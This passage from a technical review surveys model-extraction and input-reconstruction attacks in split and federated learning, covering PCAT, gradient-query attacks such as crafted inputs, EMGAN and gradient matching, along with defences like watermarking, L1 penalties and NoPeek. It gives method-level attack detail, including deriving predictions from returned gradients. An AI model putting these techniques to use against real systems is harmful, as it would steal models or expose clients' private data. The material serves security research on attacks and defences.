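These numbers are counts of how often researchers tried each pairing and don't measure how well it worked. Still, a smaller substitute is not always as poor a choice as PCAT's simpler MNIST substitute. Knowledge distillation, an established method for compressing models, also trains a small network to imitate a large one. ResNet18 is smaller than ResNet34 but still large enough for many image tasks, whereas a single convolution can do very little on its own. A substitute probably needs to be large enough for its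 task, but not necessarily as large as the victim.

Poor reporting makes it hard to separate the value of the architecture from that of the starting weights. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 29 of the 47 papers don't explicitly say what weights the substitute started from. Of the other 18, nine trained the substitute from scratch, seven started from pretrained weights, and two tried both.

Knowing the architecture is more valuable to an attacker who wants to prepare attacks on the victim model. This attacker needs adversarial examples that fool the substitute to also fool the victim, a property called transferability. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee transferability, because two networks can agree on ordinary images and still react differently to small, carefully chosen changes. Oliynyk and colleagues cite evidence that transferability is higher when the substitute has the victim's architecture.

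### Cryptanalytic extraction

In cryptanalytic extraction, the attacker treats a model's outputs as equations and solves them for its parameters, usually to get a functionally equivalent copy. The architecture matters more here because it determines the form of the equations.

Equation-solving attacks go back to at least 2016, according to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*. The simplest case is a linear model with n inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. An attacker who can see exact outputs sends all zeros to learn b, then sets one input at a time to 1 to learn each weight. This copies the model perfectly in n + 1 queries, but the attacker has to know that the model is linear. If it isn't, the same queries still produce a set of weights, but the copy gives wrong outputs for almost all inputs the attacker didn't query.

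For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the attacker can work out part of the architecture from the outputs. Consider

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − 3·ReLU(x − 4).

The output is flat up to x = 1, rises with a slope of 2 up to x = 4, and then falls with a slope of −1. Each neuron adds one bend where it switches on. An attacker who submits closely spaced values of x finds two bends and concludes that there are two neurons. The changes in slope, +2 and −3, show how strongly each neuron contributes. If the network has many input variables, the attacker can likewise count bends along a straight line through the input space. The attacker needs to know in advance that there is one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, but not how many neurons it has.

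This count fails in deeper networks because a neuron in the second layer receives a bent signal from the first, so it may switch on and off several times along the same line. The attacker then needs to know the architecture or have an additional method for assigning each bend to a layer and a neuron.

Even functional equivalence doesn't require the victim's exact architecture. A larger network with its extra neurons switched off can compute the same function, though a smaller one may be unable to. Only an attacker who wants to recover the victim's own parameters, up to changes that don't affect the function, such as reordering neurons, needs the exact architecture, because the copy needs a matching position for each parameter.

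An attacker can also learn an architecture through side channels. Oliynyk and colleagues list attacks that reveal a model's exact properties from a device's electromagnetic emissions, power consumption, timing or cache. A split-learning server would need to observe the client's machine in a similar way.

A split-learning server cannot use these query methods on the client model because it cannot choose the model's inputs. Attacks such as PCAT also have a different goal and use different information, so cryptanalytic extraction's strong need for the architecture is poor evidence that they need it too.

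### Public starting weights in language models

When a client fine-tunes a public language model, a server that can identify the model learns more than the architecture. The client's parameters at any point in training are

θ = θ₀ + Δ,

where θ₀ are the public weights and Δ is everything that fine-tuning has changed. The server has to find only Δ, and any layers that the client keeps frozen are not secret at all.

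LoRA makes the missing part much smaller. For a d × d weight matrix, it restricts the change to a product Δ = BA, where B is d × r and A is r × d. With d = 768 and r = 8, the full matrix has 589,824 entries, while B and A together have 12,288, about 2% as many. A server that knows the public weights and r has to find only those 12,288 entries.

Yao and Li's experiment with GPT-2 is nearly the reverse of the mismatch tests, because it keeps the architecture fixed and varies how well the server knows the parameters. With dropout off, the server did only slightly worse when its copy of the parameters was off by one update. A complete fine-tuning run makes many updates, so this result is weaker evidence about a server that still has only the public weights when fine-tuning ends.

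A server trying to steal the model's functionality can use the public version of the client's layers as a working substitute from the start. The accuracy gap between this substitute and the client's actual layers depends on how much fine-tuning changed the client's layers and how far the server's layers have adapted to those changes. The server could try to reduce the gap with PCAT's method, starting from θ₀ instead of random parameters.

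Studies of image classifiers also suggest that pretrained weights help the attacker a lot. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a pretrained substitute had a significant advantage over one trained from scratch. In an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, sharing the victim's random starting weights made almost no difference on test images. The two results are consistent because random weights contain no information about the task, while pretrained weights already contain much of what the finished model has learned.

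An attacker with a different base model may be unable to make up for the missing knowledge. Oliynyk and colleagues describe how Gudibande and colleagues tried to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning open language models. The copies learned ChatGPT's style but remained far less reliable on facts. Those attackers had neither ChatGPT's architecture nor its weights, whereas a server in split fine-tuning starts from the same base model as its victim.

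## When clients copy the server's part

A client in split federated learning can also try to copy the server model. Li and colleagues study a malicious client that holds the whole client model and knows the server model's architecture and loss function. It doesn't know the server model's parameters and never receives predictions from the server, but it does receive gradients, because honest clients need them for training.

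### Why the server withholds its predictions

If the server returned predictions, the client could use the standard attacks on online prediction services, which would be easier than usual because the client already has the first layers. Li and colleagues tried three such attacks on VGG-11, an eleven-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Two of them, CopyCat CNN and a version of Knockoff Nets, used the victim's predictions to label images from CIFAR-100. They produced very accurate copies even when the server held many layers. The third used no real images and accurately copied a five-layer server model with two million queries.

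In a two-part network, the server can withhold its predictions because the client doesn't need them for training, but in a U-shaped network it cannot. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the server sends the client its logits, the raw class scores, so that the client can compute the loss. The client therefore sees the server model's complete output for every input. This arrangement keeps the labels secret from the server, but it makes the server model easier to copy.

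Gradients can also give away predictions in a two-part network. If the client sends intermediate outputs Z with the label c, and training uses the usual cross-entropy loss, the server returns

G_c = Jᵀ(p − e_c),

where p − e_c is the predicted probabilities minus the label, as in UnSplit's label attack, and J describes how the class scores change with Z. Suppose there are two classes and the server model predicts (0.8, 0.2). Then p − e_c is (−0.2, 0.2) for the first label and (0.8, −0.8) for the second. The two gradients point in opposite directions and the second is four times as long. A client that sends the same Z with each label can measure this ratio and work out the 80%, without knowing J.

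With more classes, the gradients satisfy Σ p_c G_c = 0, and if Z contains enough numbers, generally only one set of probabilities satisfies this equation. The client could send all the labels in one batch so the server model doesn't change between them. Batch normalisation, which rescales each example using the rest of its batch, would complicate the calculation. The method follows from the algebra, but none of Li and colleagues' attacks uses it, so their results don't show how well it would work.

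### Five ways to train the copy

Gradients can reveal the hidden part's parameters if it is simple enough. For a single linear function f(x) = wᵀx, the gradient with respect to x is w, so one query reveals every weight. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on a two-layer ReLU network, where gradients reveal each neuron's combined weights but not their sign, and the attacker needs a prediction to determine the sign. For deeper server models, Li and colleagues train a substitute instead. In all five of their attacks, the client attaches a randomly initialised substitute to the real client model. The attacks differ in which examples they use and how they use the gradients.

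| Attack | Data the client needs | Use of the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs (Craft-ME) | None | Turn random noise into training examples |
| Generator (GAN-ME) | None | Train a network that produces examples |
| Gradient matching (GM-ME) | Similar images from another task | Serve as targets for the substitute |
| Training on a subset (Train-ME) | Some of the real training images | None |
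| Soft labels (SoftTrain-ME) | Some of the real training images | Refine the labels |

To craft an input, the client starts with random noise, picks a class and sends the noise with that label. It uses the gradient the server returns to change the input so that the loss falls, and repeats this 20 or 50 times. The server model then assigns the input to that class with high confidence, and the client saves the input as a labelled example. At 20 steps each, 100,000 queries produce 5,000 examples.

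The generator attack trains a network to produce such inputs from random numbers and a class label. The images don't look natural. Without an extra term that rewards variety, the generator tends to produce nearly the same image for every example of a class.

In gradient matching, the client uses real images from a similar dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 victim. It trains the substitute S to have the same gradients as the server model V. With C for the client model, it minimises

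‖∇ₓ ℓ(S(C(x)), y) − ∇ₓ ℓ(V(C(x)), y)‖²

for several labels y per image. Each step requires second derivatives, so this attack took about 93 minutes on one graphics card, compared with about five minutes for training on a subset.

Training on a subset is ordinary supervised learning. In the soft-label version, the client also requests a gradient for every class. It gives the true class most of the weight and divides the small remainder among the other classes according to how closely their gradients match the direction of the true class's gradient. The substitute can then learn, for example, that the victim model treats cats as more similar to dogs than to lorries.

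Training on a subset requires no unusual messages, so a passive client can do it. In the other attacks, the client sends noise, or real images with unsuitable labels, and the server model trains on these too. When Li and colleagues trained the network from scratch, these inputs lowered the victim's accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

### How accurate the copies were

Li and colleagues tested the attacks on a VGG-11 network that scored 91.89% on CIFAR-10. In the fine-tuning tests, the network was already trained and its server model changed little or not at all, so repeating a query always returned nearly the same gradient. The attacking client could make 100,000 gradient queries, or had 1,000 training images for the attacks that need them. In the other tests, ten clients trained the network from scratch, and an attacker with real data had 5,000 images. The table gives each stolen network's accuracy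 in per cent, by the number of layers on the server.

| Attack | Fine-tuning, 2 layers | Fine-tuning, 5 | Fine-tuning, 8 | From scratch, 2 layers | From scratch, 5 | From scratch, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | 91.64 | 83.46 | 35.48 | 85.99 | 35.58 | 15.34 |
| Generator | 91.86 | 84.93 | 18.82 | 85.99 | 40.03 | 17.49 |
| Gradient matching | 92.02 | 80.28 | 12.45 | 53.06 | 12.13 | 10.88 |
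| Training on a subset | 92.05 | 90.82 | 70.28 | 90.58 | 89.86 | 78.64 |
| Soft labels | 91.99 | 90.48 | 71.32 | 90.31 | 87.02 | 56.78 |
| Whole network trained anew | 49.64 | 49.64 | 49.64 | 72.63 | 72.63 | 72.63 |

With two server layers and steady gradients, every attack succeeded. Gradient matching reached 99.87% fidelity, meaning its copy disagreed with the original on about 13 of 10,000 test images. With eight server layers, the attacks that used no training images failed.

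The gradients are less useful when the network trains from scratch, because an input that suits the server model in one epoch (a full pass through the training data) may not suit it later. Li and colleagues started the three attacks that use no training images at epoch 160 of 200, when the server model was changing more slowly, but gradient matching still failed. They write that attacks without training data reached about 86% accuracy against five server layers, but their table lists that accuracy for two layers and at most 40% for five.

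The results also depend on the task and network. With 1,000 images and five server layers, training on a subset came close to the original model's accuracy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of house-number photographs, but fell more than 20 points short on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the gap was about 10 points even with only two layers on the server.

All these accuracies may be slightly too high. Li and colleagues report the best score each substitute reached on the validation images, and for fine-tuning they also picked the best settings. A real attacker wouldn't have those images to guide these choices.

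An attacker can use the copies to prepare further attacks on the victim. Li and colleagues used networks stolen with 1,000 images to make adversarial examples intended to make the victim predict a chosen wrong class. All of these examples fooled the victim when the server held five layers, and 34.2% did when it held eight.

### Known parameters against known architecture

The last row of the accuracy table shows how much the client model's parameters help the attacker. The attacker in that row knows the full architecture and has the same images as the attacker that trains on a subset, but it trains all eleven layers from random values. With 1,000 images, it scored 49.64%. Starting from the real client model raised accuracy to 90.82% when the server held five layers, a gain of about 41 points. The gain was about 21 points when the server held eight layers and the client held three.

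The client model is so valuable to the attacker because all the clients trained it together, on about 50,000 images. The attacker only has to learn what the remaining layers do. PCAT exploits this joint training from the server's side. In the tests from scratch, where the attacker had 5,000 images, the client model's parameters added 17 points at five server layers and 6 at eight. The gain was smaller here probably in part because the attacker had more data, although the training setting also differed.

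To test how much knowing the architecture helps the attacker, Li and colleagues kept the client model and varied the substitute's design. They made it longer or shorter by adding or removing one fully connected layer, and wider or thinner by doubling or halving the number of channels, the separate feature maps that each convolutional layer produces. The server held five layers, the gradients were steady, and the attacker could make up to 10,000 queries.

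| Attack | Same architecture (%) | Longer (%) | Shorter (%) | Wider (%) | Thinner (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | 76.67 | 75.05 | 77.90 | 79.00 | 74.86 |
| Generator | 80.57 | 75.95 | 76.66 | 74.27 | 65.69 |
| Gradient matching | 65.77 | 11.41 | 18.04 | 14.77 | 14.42 |
| Training on a subset | 90.82 | 90.33 | 90.76 | 90.72 | 90.10 |
| Soft labels | 90.57 | 90.43 | 90.66 | 90.62 | 90.10 |

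A client with 1,000 training images lost at most 0.72 points by choosing the wrong architecture. This agrees with the tests of mismatched substitutes for a client model. The generator attack lost more, between 4 and 15 points. Gradient matching fell almost to the level of random guessing with every wrong architecture.

Li and colleagues don't explain why gradient matching is the exception. At least one of the wrong designs, the wider substitute, could reproduce the server model exactly, so the problem is more likely to be in training than in size.

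The other attacks only require the substitute to give the right labels, which many different networks can do. Gradient matching also requires it to respond to small changes in the input exactly as the victim does. Suppose two models both predict "cat" whenever an input x is positive, but the "cat" score rises with a slope of 1 in one and 5 in the other. Their predictions always match, yet under gradient matching each would count as a poor copy of the other. In a deep network, these slopes depend on the weights of all the layers together, and a substitute with a different layout may never find weights that produce the right slopes. Even with the right architecture, gradient matching failed to converge when the server held many layers.

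A client without training images could avoid this problem by choosing another attack. In the VGG-11 test, its best result was 80.57% with the right architecture and 79.00% with a wrong one, so knowing the architecture added 1.57 points. The benefit may be larger for other networks. On MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, with five blocks on the server and steady gradients, gradient matching reached 91.86%, while crafted inputs reached 61.08% and the generator 57.61%. Li and colleagues didn't test mismatched substitutes on that network, but if gradient matching also needs the right architecture there, a client with similar images but no training images could gain up to 30 points from knowing it.

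### EMGAN attacks throughout training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EMGAN*, improved the generator attack for networks that train from scratch. Their client also knows the server model's architecture. EMGAN makes three changes:

- The client trains its substitute from the first epoch instead of waiting until the server model is nearly finished.
- It uses ten generators in turn, which makes the artificial images more varied.
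- It blends images, sends the blends to the server and uses the returned gradients to train the generators.

The blending rule is X = clip(X_syn + α · X_real, −1, 1), where X_syn is an artificial image, X_real is a real one and clip limits values to the range from −1 to 1. The client draws α at random between 0.4 and 0.6. A client with no real images blends two artificial ones. The server model had low confidence on images made by ordinary blending, but its confidence stayed high when the generators were trained on the blends.

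In the main tests, the client held six layers of VGG-11 and the server held the other five. The table shows how each change affected the accuracy of the stolen CIFAR-10 network.

| Version | No training images (%) | 50 training images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | 45.45 (generator) | 71.71 (training on a subset) |
| Start in the first epoch | 74.06 | 76.45 |
| Add one generator | – | 79.47 |
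| Use ten generators | 75.45 | 80.53 |
| Add blending (complete EMGAN) | 81.25 | 83.65 |

When the attacker has no training images, most of the improvement comes from starting the attack early. The changing server model, which had spoiled the earlier attacks, gives the generator a changing target, so the generator produces more varied examples. Gao and Zhang also found that PCAT worked better during training than after it. Li, Chen and colleagues report that a substitute trained on changing gradients learned more slowly than one trained on steady gradients but ended up more accurate.

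EMGAN's advantage shrinks quickly as the client gets more data. With 200 training images, EMGAN reached 85.85% and simple training on a subset reached 83.35%. An attacker with a few hundred real images can therefore do nearly as well without generators or gradient queries.

Those images have to cover all the classes. When each client had images of only two classes, EMGAN with real data scored 19.49%, about the same as a network that recognises only two of ten classes. The version without real data scored 65.47%, because it can generate examples of every class. PCAT could recognise classes missing from its data because the server kept the trained last layers, but a malicious client has to train those layers itself.

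Li and colleagues' earlier result of 79.30% was for a client that trained on images from only two CIFAR-10 classes, with five layers on the server. This is hard to believe, because nothing in that training would teach the substitute to recognize the other eight classes. The experiment probably differed from its description.

### Where to cut the network

Giving the server more layers makes its model harder to copy, but it also makes the clients' inputs easier to reconstruct. In Li and colleagues' VGG-11 tests, moving from four server layers to five lowered the stolen model's accuracy only from 91.02% to 90.23%, but it nearly halved the mean squared error of a curious server's image reconstructions, from 0.0217 to 0.0114. The server's model gained substantial protection only when the server had around eight layers, which left the clients with three.

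Li, Chen and colleagues put the clients' privacy first and give the client the fewest layers for which the reconstruction error exceeds 0.025. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 this is six, the cut at which EMGAN stole a network with over 80% accuracy. The number depends on which reconstruction attack is used to measure the error. In the 2023 experiments, the error at the same cut was only 0.0114, which is below the threshold.

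A better defence against reconstruction would ease the conflict, because clients could then hold fewer layers without exposing their data. When Li, Chen and colleagues reduced the client model from six layers to between three and five, EMGAN became much less effective. They recommend designing the defences against reconstruction and model stealing together.

Similar considerations apply to language models in split inference, where a client and a server jointly run a trained model. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) notes that leaving most layers on the server lets the owner keep the parameters and architecture private. It also finds that the risk of input reconstruction varies strongly from layer to layer. The owner may therefore be able to find an early cut that leaks relatively little, without giving the client many more layers.

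### Two defences and their costs

Li and colleagues propose making the client model less useful to an attacker by adding an L1 penalty, λ · Σ|θ|, to the training loss, where θ are the client model's parameters. The penalty pushes many weights towards zero, so the client model extracts less information from an image and leaves more of the processing to the server model. The table shows the effect on an attacker with 1,000 training images.

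| Penalty strength, λ | Original, 5 server layers (%) | Copy (%) | Gap (points) | Original, 4 server layers (%) | Copy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71 | 90.23 | 1.48 | 91.45 | 91.02 | 0.43 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43 | 87.45 | 2.98 | 90.66 | 89.44 | 1.22 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37 | 82.18 | 6.19 | 87.90 | 86.24 | 1.66 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00 | 76.45 | 8.55 | 82.96 | 80.56 | 2.40 |

With five server layers, the strongest penalty widened the accuracy gap by 7 points but lowered the original network's accuracy by almost as much. With four, it lowered the original's accuracy by 8.5 points and widened the gap by only 2. The weakest penalty seems to offer the best trade-off. With five server layers, it lowered the original's accuracy by 1.28 points and more than doubled the reconstruction error, from 0.0114 to 0.0270. It therefore also protected the clients' images, and did so better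 than the stronger penalties.

Li, Chen and colleagues consider the drop in accuracy too large and suggest withholding some gradients instead. An attacker's artificial inputs usually have a much lower loss than honest clients' images, because the attacker designs them that way. The server therefore returns gradients only when a client's loss is above a threshold based on the average. This cut EMGAN's accuracy from 81% to 38% when the attacker had no training images, but only from about 83% to 75% when it had a few. Simple training on a subset doesn't use gradients from the server, so this defence cannot stop it. The defence also fails when honest clients have little data, because their losses are then similar to the attacker's.

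### Watermarks in split federated learning

Several newer defences aim to prove theft after it happens. A watermark is a hidden mark that an owner can later detect in a model, and whether it survives depends on which part of the network carries it. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes RISE, a scheme in which both the server and the clients mark the network. The server adds a term to its loss so that multiplying certain weights by a secret matrix gives numbers whose signs encode a secret bit string. Each client adds a secret pattern to a few of its images and gives them a chosen wrong label, so that the trained network responds to the pattern in a way only that client can predict.

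With ten clients on CIFAR-10, RISE detected the server's mark every time and the clients' marks 99.32% of the time. RISE lowered accuracy by less than 1.2 points in eight of nine combinations of network and dataset, and by 3.47 points in the ninth. The marks survived further training and reduced numerical precision. Heavy pruning, which removes weights, weakened the clients' marks but also ruined the network.

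All these removal tests start from a copy of the marked parameters. In Li and colleagues' attacks, the clients never obtain the server model's parameters and train new ones from random values. Their copies would therefore probably lack the server's mark, and Tang and colleagues don't test RISE against such an attack.

Sigil, the scheme of Dai and colleagues, may suit this threat better because it marks the part that the client holds. The server adds a small signal to the gradients it returns, which gradually trains the client model to produce intermediate outputs that yield a secret string of bits when multiplied by a secret matrix. A signal limited to 1% of the normal gradient's size embedded at least 99% of the bits, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any test. With 80% of the weights pruned, at least 87.5% of the bits still matched, above the 70% that Dai and colleagues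 require as proof.

If a thief built a complete network around the real client model, that network would still contain Sigil's mark. The thief could remove the mark by training new first layers, but would then lose the parameters that make the theft so easy. Dai and colleagues designed Sigil for clients that redistribute their part of a U-shaped network, and they don't test it on networks with a newly trained server part.

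Lin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Example Based Fingerprinting for Robust Copyright Protection in Split Learning*, test a retrained copy. They add 100 slightly altered images with deliberately wrong labels to the training set, then check whether a suspect network gives those same wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 0.65 points, and the network gave the assigned wrong label for 98% of the marked images. So did a network stolen by inferring the training labels, probably because the attacker trained it on the marked images along with the rest of the training set. If a client trains its copy only on its own images, the marked ones might not be among them.

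Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Cooperative Split Learning*, try to make a stolen copy useless as well as traceable. Several parties each train a segment of the server's part and embed watermarks that are cryptographically linked across segments. The data owner also replaces each true class with several secret pseudo-labels. Outsiders who trained substitutes on the network's outputs got about 1% accuracy, no better than random guessing, because they couldn't map the pseudo-labels back to the true classes. An attacker with a few correctly labelled examples might get around this defence by submitting them and noting which pseudo-labels come back for each class.

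## Trials of defences

A client that wants to stop the server from copying its model could start by not revealing the model's architecture. This takes no extra computation and doesn't lower accuracy, but it helps only if the client can keep the architecture secret and the server needs to know it to copy the model.

### Keeping the architecture secret

Zhu and colleagues assume that the server knows the client's architecture because the parties have to agree on a network and where to split it before they start, both to exchange messages and to make sure that training converges. A network that is too large for the task will overfit and one that is too small will underfit, so the parties need to judge the size of the whole network. Erdoğan and colleagues make the same assumption because the server often controls the design.

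Despite both obstacles, a client with the expertise to choose its own layers could still keep its architecture secret. A hospital that relies on the server's operator to design the network can't, because the operator already knows the design. The architecture is also hard to hide when the parties fine-tune a public language model, because the server holds the later layers of the same model.

The format of the client's output reveals part of the client's architecture. When ResNet-20 is cut at level 4, 5 or 6, the client turns each 32 × 32 image into 32 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. The server needs this arrangement because its first layer is convolutional. Whoever runs the server can therefore infer that the client halves the image's resolution and that the client's last convolution probably has 32 filters. The format doesn't reveal the client's depth, because clients with 9, 11 or 13 layers all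 produce the same one.

Attackers outside split learning can discover an architecture by querying the model or observing its hardware. A split-learning server cannot send queries, but it sees when each message arrives, so timing is the hardware trace it could most easily observe. However, timing depends on the client's hardware and connection as well as the architecture, and neither Zhu's group nor Erdoğan's tested how much a server could learn from it.

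Keeping the client's architecture secret should stop UnSplit in its published form, because the server needs that architecture to build its copy. The server could guess an architecture, but without any real images it would have no reliable way to check the guess, since even a wrong copy can closely match the intermediate outputs.

Hiding the client's architecture from the server doesn't stop PCAT, SDAR or FORA, which can all use a different architecture and usually work almost as well. It also does little against UnSplit's label attack, because the server can work out the shape of a single final layer. Hiding the server's architecture from clients defeats gradient matching but hardly affects a client that trains on real images. In both cases, secrecy mainly helps against attackers who lack suitable examples.

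### Choosing layers that are harder to copy

A client may protect itself better by choosing its layers carefully than by hiding them. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues argue in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection* (2024) that clients should use fully connected layers, because these leave the server with many equally good explanations of what it receives.

Their argument extends the algebra behind UnSplit's wrong matches. Write the client's images as the rows of a table X and its weights as W, so that the intermediate outputs are XW. Let U be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects the data without changing any distances. Then UUᵀ is the identity matrix, and

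(XU)(UᵀW) = XW.

A client with rotated images and correspondingly rotated weights therefore sends the same numbers as the real client. The two also remain indistinguishable during training. If G is the gradient that the server returns and γ is the size of the training step, the rotated client's new weights are

UᵀW − γ(XU)ᵀG = Uᵀ(W − γXᵀG).

The right-hand side is the real client's new weights, rotated by the same amount, so all later outputs match too. If the server knows nothing about what the images look like, it cannot tell the real images from any rotated version. The result holds exactly for ordinary gradient descent, but not for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately.

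A convolutional layer rules out most of these rotations. To test whether this matters in practice, Semenov and colleagues ran UnSplit against both kinds of client. On the two greyscale datasets, the fully connected client held a single layer. On CIFAR-10, they used MLP-Mixer, an image classifier with fully connected layers near its input. The output error in the table is the mean squared difference between the client's intermediate outputs and those the copy produces from the guessed images.

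| | Original network's accuracy (%) | Output error | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.68 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.42 | 0.00000003 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89.23 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 88.31 | 0.00004 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 93.61 | 0.004 | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP-Mixer | 89.29 | 0.000006 | 1.398 |

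The copy matched the intermediate outputs of the fully connected clients almost perfectly, yet the attack failed to recover the images. Raising the weight of UnSplit's smoothness term to 100 didn't help. On Fashion-MNIST, the image error was lower for the fully connected client even though its recovered images looked worse. Semenov and colleagues attribute this to differences in the background pixels.

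Despite the near-perfect match, the server's copy of the model would probably produce the wrong outputs from real images, because it produced the right outputs from the wrong ones. If so, a fully connected layer protects both the client's images and its model from UnSplit, but Semenov and colleagues didn't measure the copy's accuracy. They made their main comparison with one layer on the client's side because they couldn't fully reproduce UnSplit's published results at deeper cuts.

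The server knew the architecture in these tests, so the protection came from the choice of layers and not from keeping the architecture secret. It reduced the original network's accuracy by 0.3 points on MNIST, 0.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 4.3 on CIFAR-10.

Using a fully connected client should protect much less against PCAT, which Semenov and colleagues didn't test, because training on real, labelled images would correct wrongly rotated weights. Feature-space hijacking, the active attack of Pasquini and colleagues, failed against fully connected clients even though its server has real images. That attack trains the client's own model against a discriminator, and the model ended up mapping many classes to a few kinds of output. SDAR and FORA also use discriminators, but they train a substitute model that the server designs, so this result may not apply to them.

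### Leaving more layers with the client

Moving the cut deeper hides more of the network from the server and leaves it a smaller server model to exploit. Gao and Zhang tested this with MobileNet on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and on which the original network scored about 80%. PCAT's accuracy fell from 79.01% with one layer (a group of smaller layers) on the client's side to 78.23% with two, 75.33% with three and 68.63% with four. Each additional layer lowered accuracy more than the one before, but even with four hidden, the stolen network classified more than two-thirds of the test images correctly.

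Adding layers to the client without taking any from the server seems to give little protection against PCAT. In another test on Tiny ImageNet, Gao and Zhang gave the client two more blocks and left the server's part unchanged. PCAT's accuracy barely changed, from 74.52% to 74.75%. Making the client's blocks wider lowered it to 73.70%. Gao and Zhang don't report the accuracy of the enlarged original networks, so the gap between PCAT's accuracy and theirs may have changed more than these figures suggest. Still, one would expect these results if PCAT draws most of its knowledge from the server model.

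Zhu and colleagues tested the extreme case of this defence, level 9 of ResNet-20, where the client holds every convolutional layer and the server has only the final classification layer, with 650 parameters. SDAR's image error still fell as training went on. They conclude that moving the cut is not a viable defence against SDAR, but they measured only recovered images. The server's one layer contributes very little to a stolen classifier, so this test is weaker evidence that the server could steal a deep client model.

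A deeper cut requires the client to do more computing. In ResNet-20, the client holds 11% of the parameters at level 4 and 46% at level 7. Its share of the work is larger, because early layers process bigger grids of numbers. In a standard ResNet-20, the client does about 45% of the multiplications at level 4 and 77% at level 7. At level 9 it does almost all of them and has little reason to use a server. Erdoğan and colleagues describe depth as a way to get more security in exchange for more computing, without any guarantee. A deeper cut also makes the server's part easier for clients to copy.

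Narrower layers use fewer of the client's resources. They also make SDAR's reconstructions worse, because the client sends fewer numbers per image. Zhu and colleagues point out that this contradicts a common belief that wide models are safer because they are more complex. This finding is again about images, and a network that is too narrow will also be less accurate.

### Protecting the images may not protect the model

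Several defences reduce the information that intermediate outputs contain about the input images. These defences may not affect a substitute model that only needs to classify images correctly, because the outputs must still contain enough information for the server model to classify each image.

NoPeek, the best known of these defences, uses distance correlation. This measure compares the distances between images with the distances between their intermediate outputs. It is zero if the two are statistically independent and rises towards 1 as they become more closely related. The client adds it to the training loss:

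L = α · DCOR(X, f(X)) + (1 − α) · ℓ(g(f(X)), Y)

A larger α puts more weight on hiding the images and less on classifying them. If the client model learned to map every photograph of a cat to nearly the same point, the server could hardly reconstruct an individual photograph from that point, but the server model could still classify it as a cat. An attacker's substitute for the client model could then succeed by mapping cat photographs to the same point.

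Gao and Zhang attacked networks trained with this defence, giving the server 10 public images per class for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10. The client held two layers for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | α | Original network (%) | PCAT (%) | Accuracy gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 (no defence) | 99.00 | 98.01 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.52 | 97.27 | 1.25 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 98.10 | 96.89 | 1.21 |
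| MNIST | 0.6 | 96.98 | 93.41 | 3.57 |
| MNIST | 0.8 | 94.33 | 92.55 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 (no defence) | 93.20 | 82.77 | 10.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.56 | 75.29 | 12.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 78.64 | 64.42 | 14.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 68.04 | 60.05 | 7.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 62.61 | 55.13 | 7.47 |

On MNIST, the gap never exceeds 3.57 points. Gao and Zhang describe the gap under NoPeek as very small, which fits the MNIST results but not those for CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, the defence lowers the original network's accuracy by more than it widens the gap. At α = 0.2, the original network loses 14.6 points and the gap widens by 3.8. At α = 0.6, the original loses about 31 points and the stolen network about 28, so the gap is smaller than with no defence.

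PCAT is hard to stop in this way because it doesn't use the intermediate outputs to steal the model. But a similar defence also failed against UnSplit, which uses only those outputs. Erdoğan and colleagues trained clients that held three layers, with the logarithm of distance correlation as a penalty. At the weaker of two settings, the copy scored 98.50% on MNIST and the original 97.42%. On Fashion-MNIST, they scored 84.05% and 84.14%. At the stronger setting, the copy was within half a point of the original on both datasets, and the original's accuracy fell to 96.34% and 82.28%.

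UnSplit's copies therefore matched their victims more closely with the defence than without it. At the same depth without the penalty, the gaps between copy and original were about 4 points on MNIST and 7 on Fashion-MNIST. Erdoğan and colleagues attribute the small differences with the defence to randomness, but don't explain why the defence seems to have helped the attacker. They trained the defended networks for 10 epochs and the others for 20, which may account for some of the effect. The penalty slowed training so much on larger models that they didn't test it on CIFAR-10.

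Decorrelation gives images some protection. When Zhu and colleagues used it against SDAR on CIFAR-100, the image error rose from 0.0220 to 0.0414 at α = 0.4, while training accuracy fell only from 96.32% to 94.31%. At α = 0.8 the error was barely higher, at 0.0433, but training accuracy fell to 74.57%. They call the defence impractical because it reduces accuracy. That judgement is harsh for α = 0.4, which nearly doubled the error and lowered training accuracy by only 2 points, although accuracy on new images may have fallen further.

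In those tests the server applied the same decorrelation to its own substitute. It also applied the same dropout. Even at a dropout rate of 80%, at which training accuracy fell to 40%, the image error rose only from 0.0220 to 0.0250. L1 and L2 penalties on the weights had no clear effect. Zhu and colleagues say that SDAR withstands these measures because the substitute learns to imitate a client that uses them. The server would need to know or guess which measure the client had chosen, and Zhu and colleagues don't test a server that guesses wrong.

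### Random noise

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the intermediate outputs protected the images but made the model easier to steal. Gao and Zhang tested this on Tiny ImageNet with a server that had 50 images per class.

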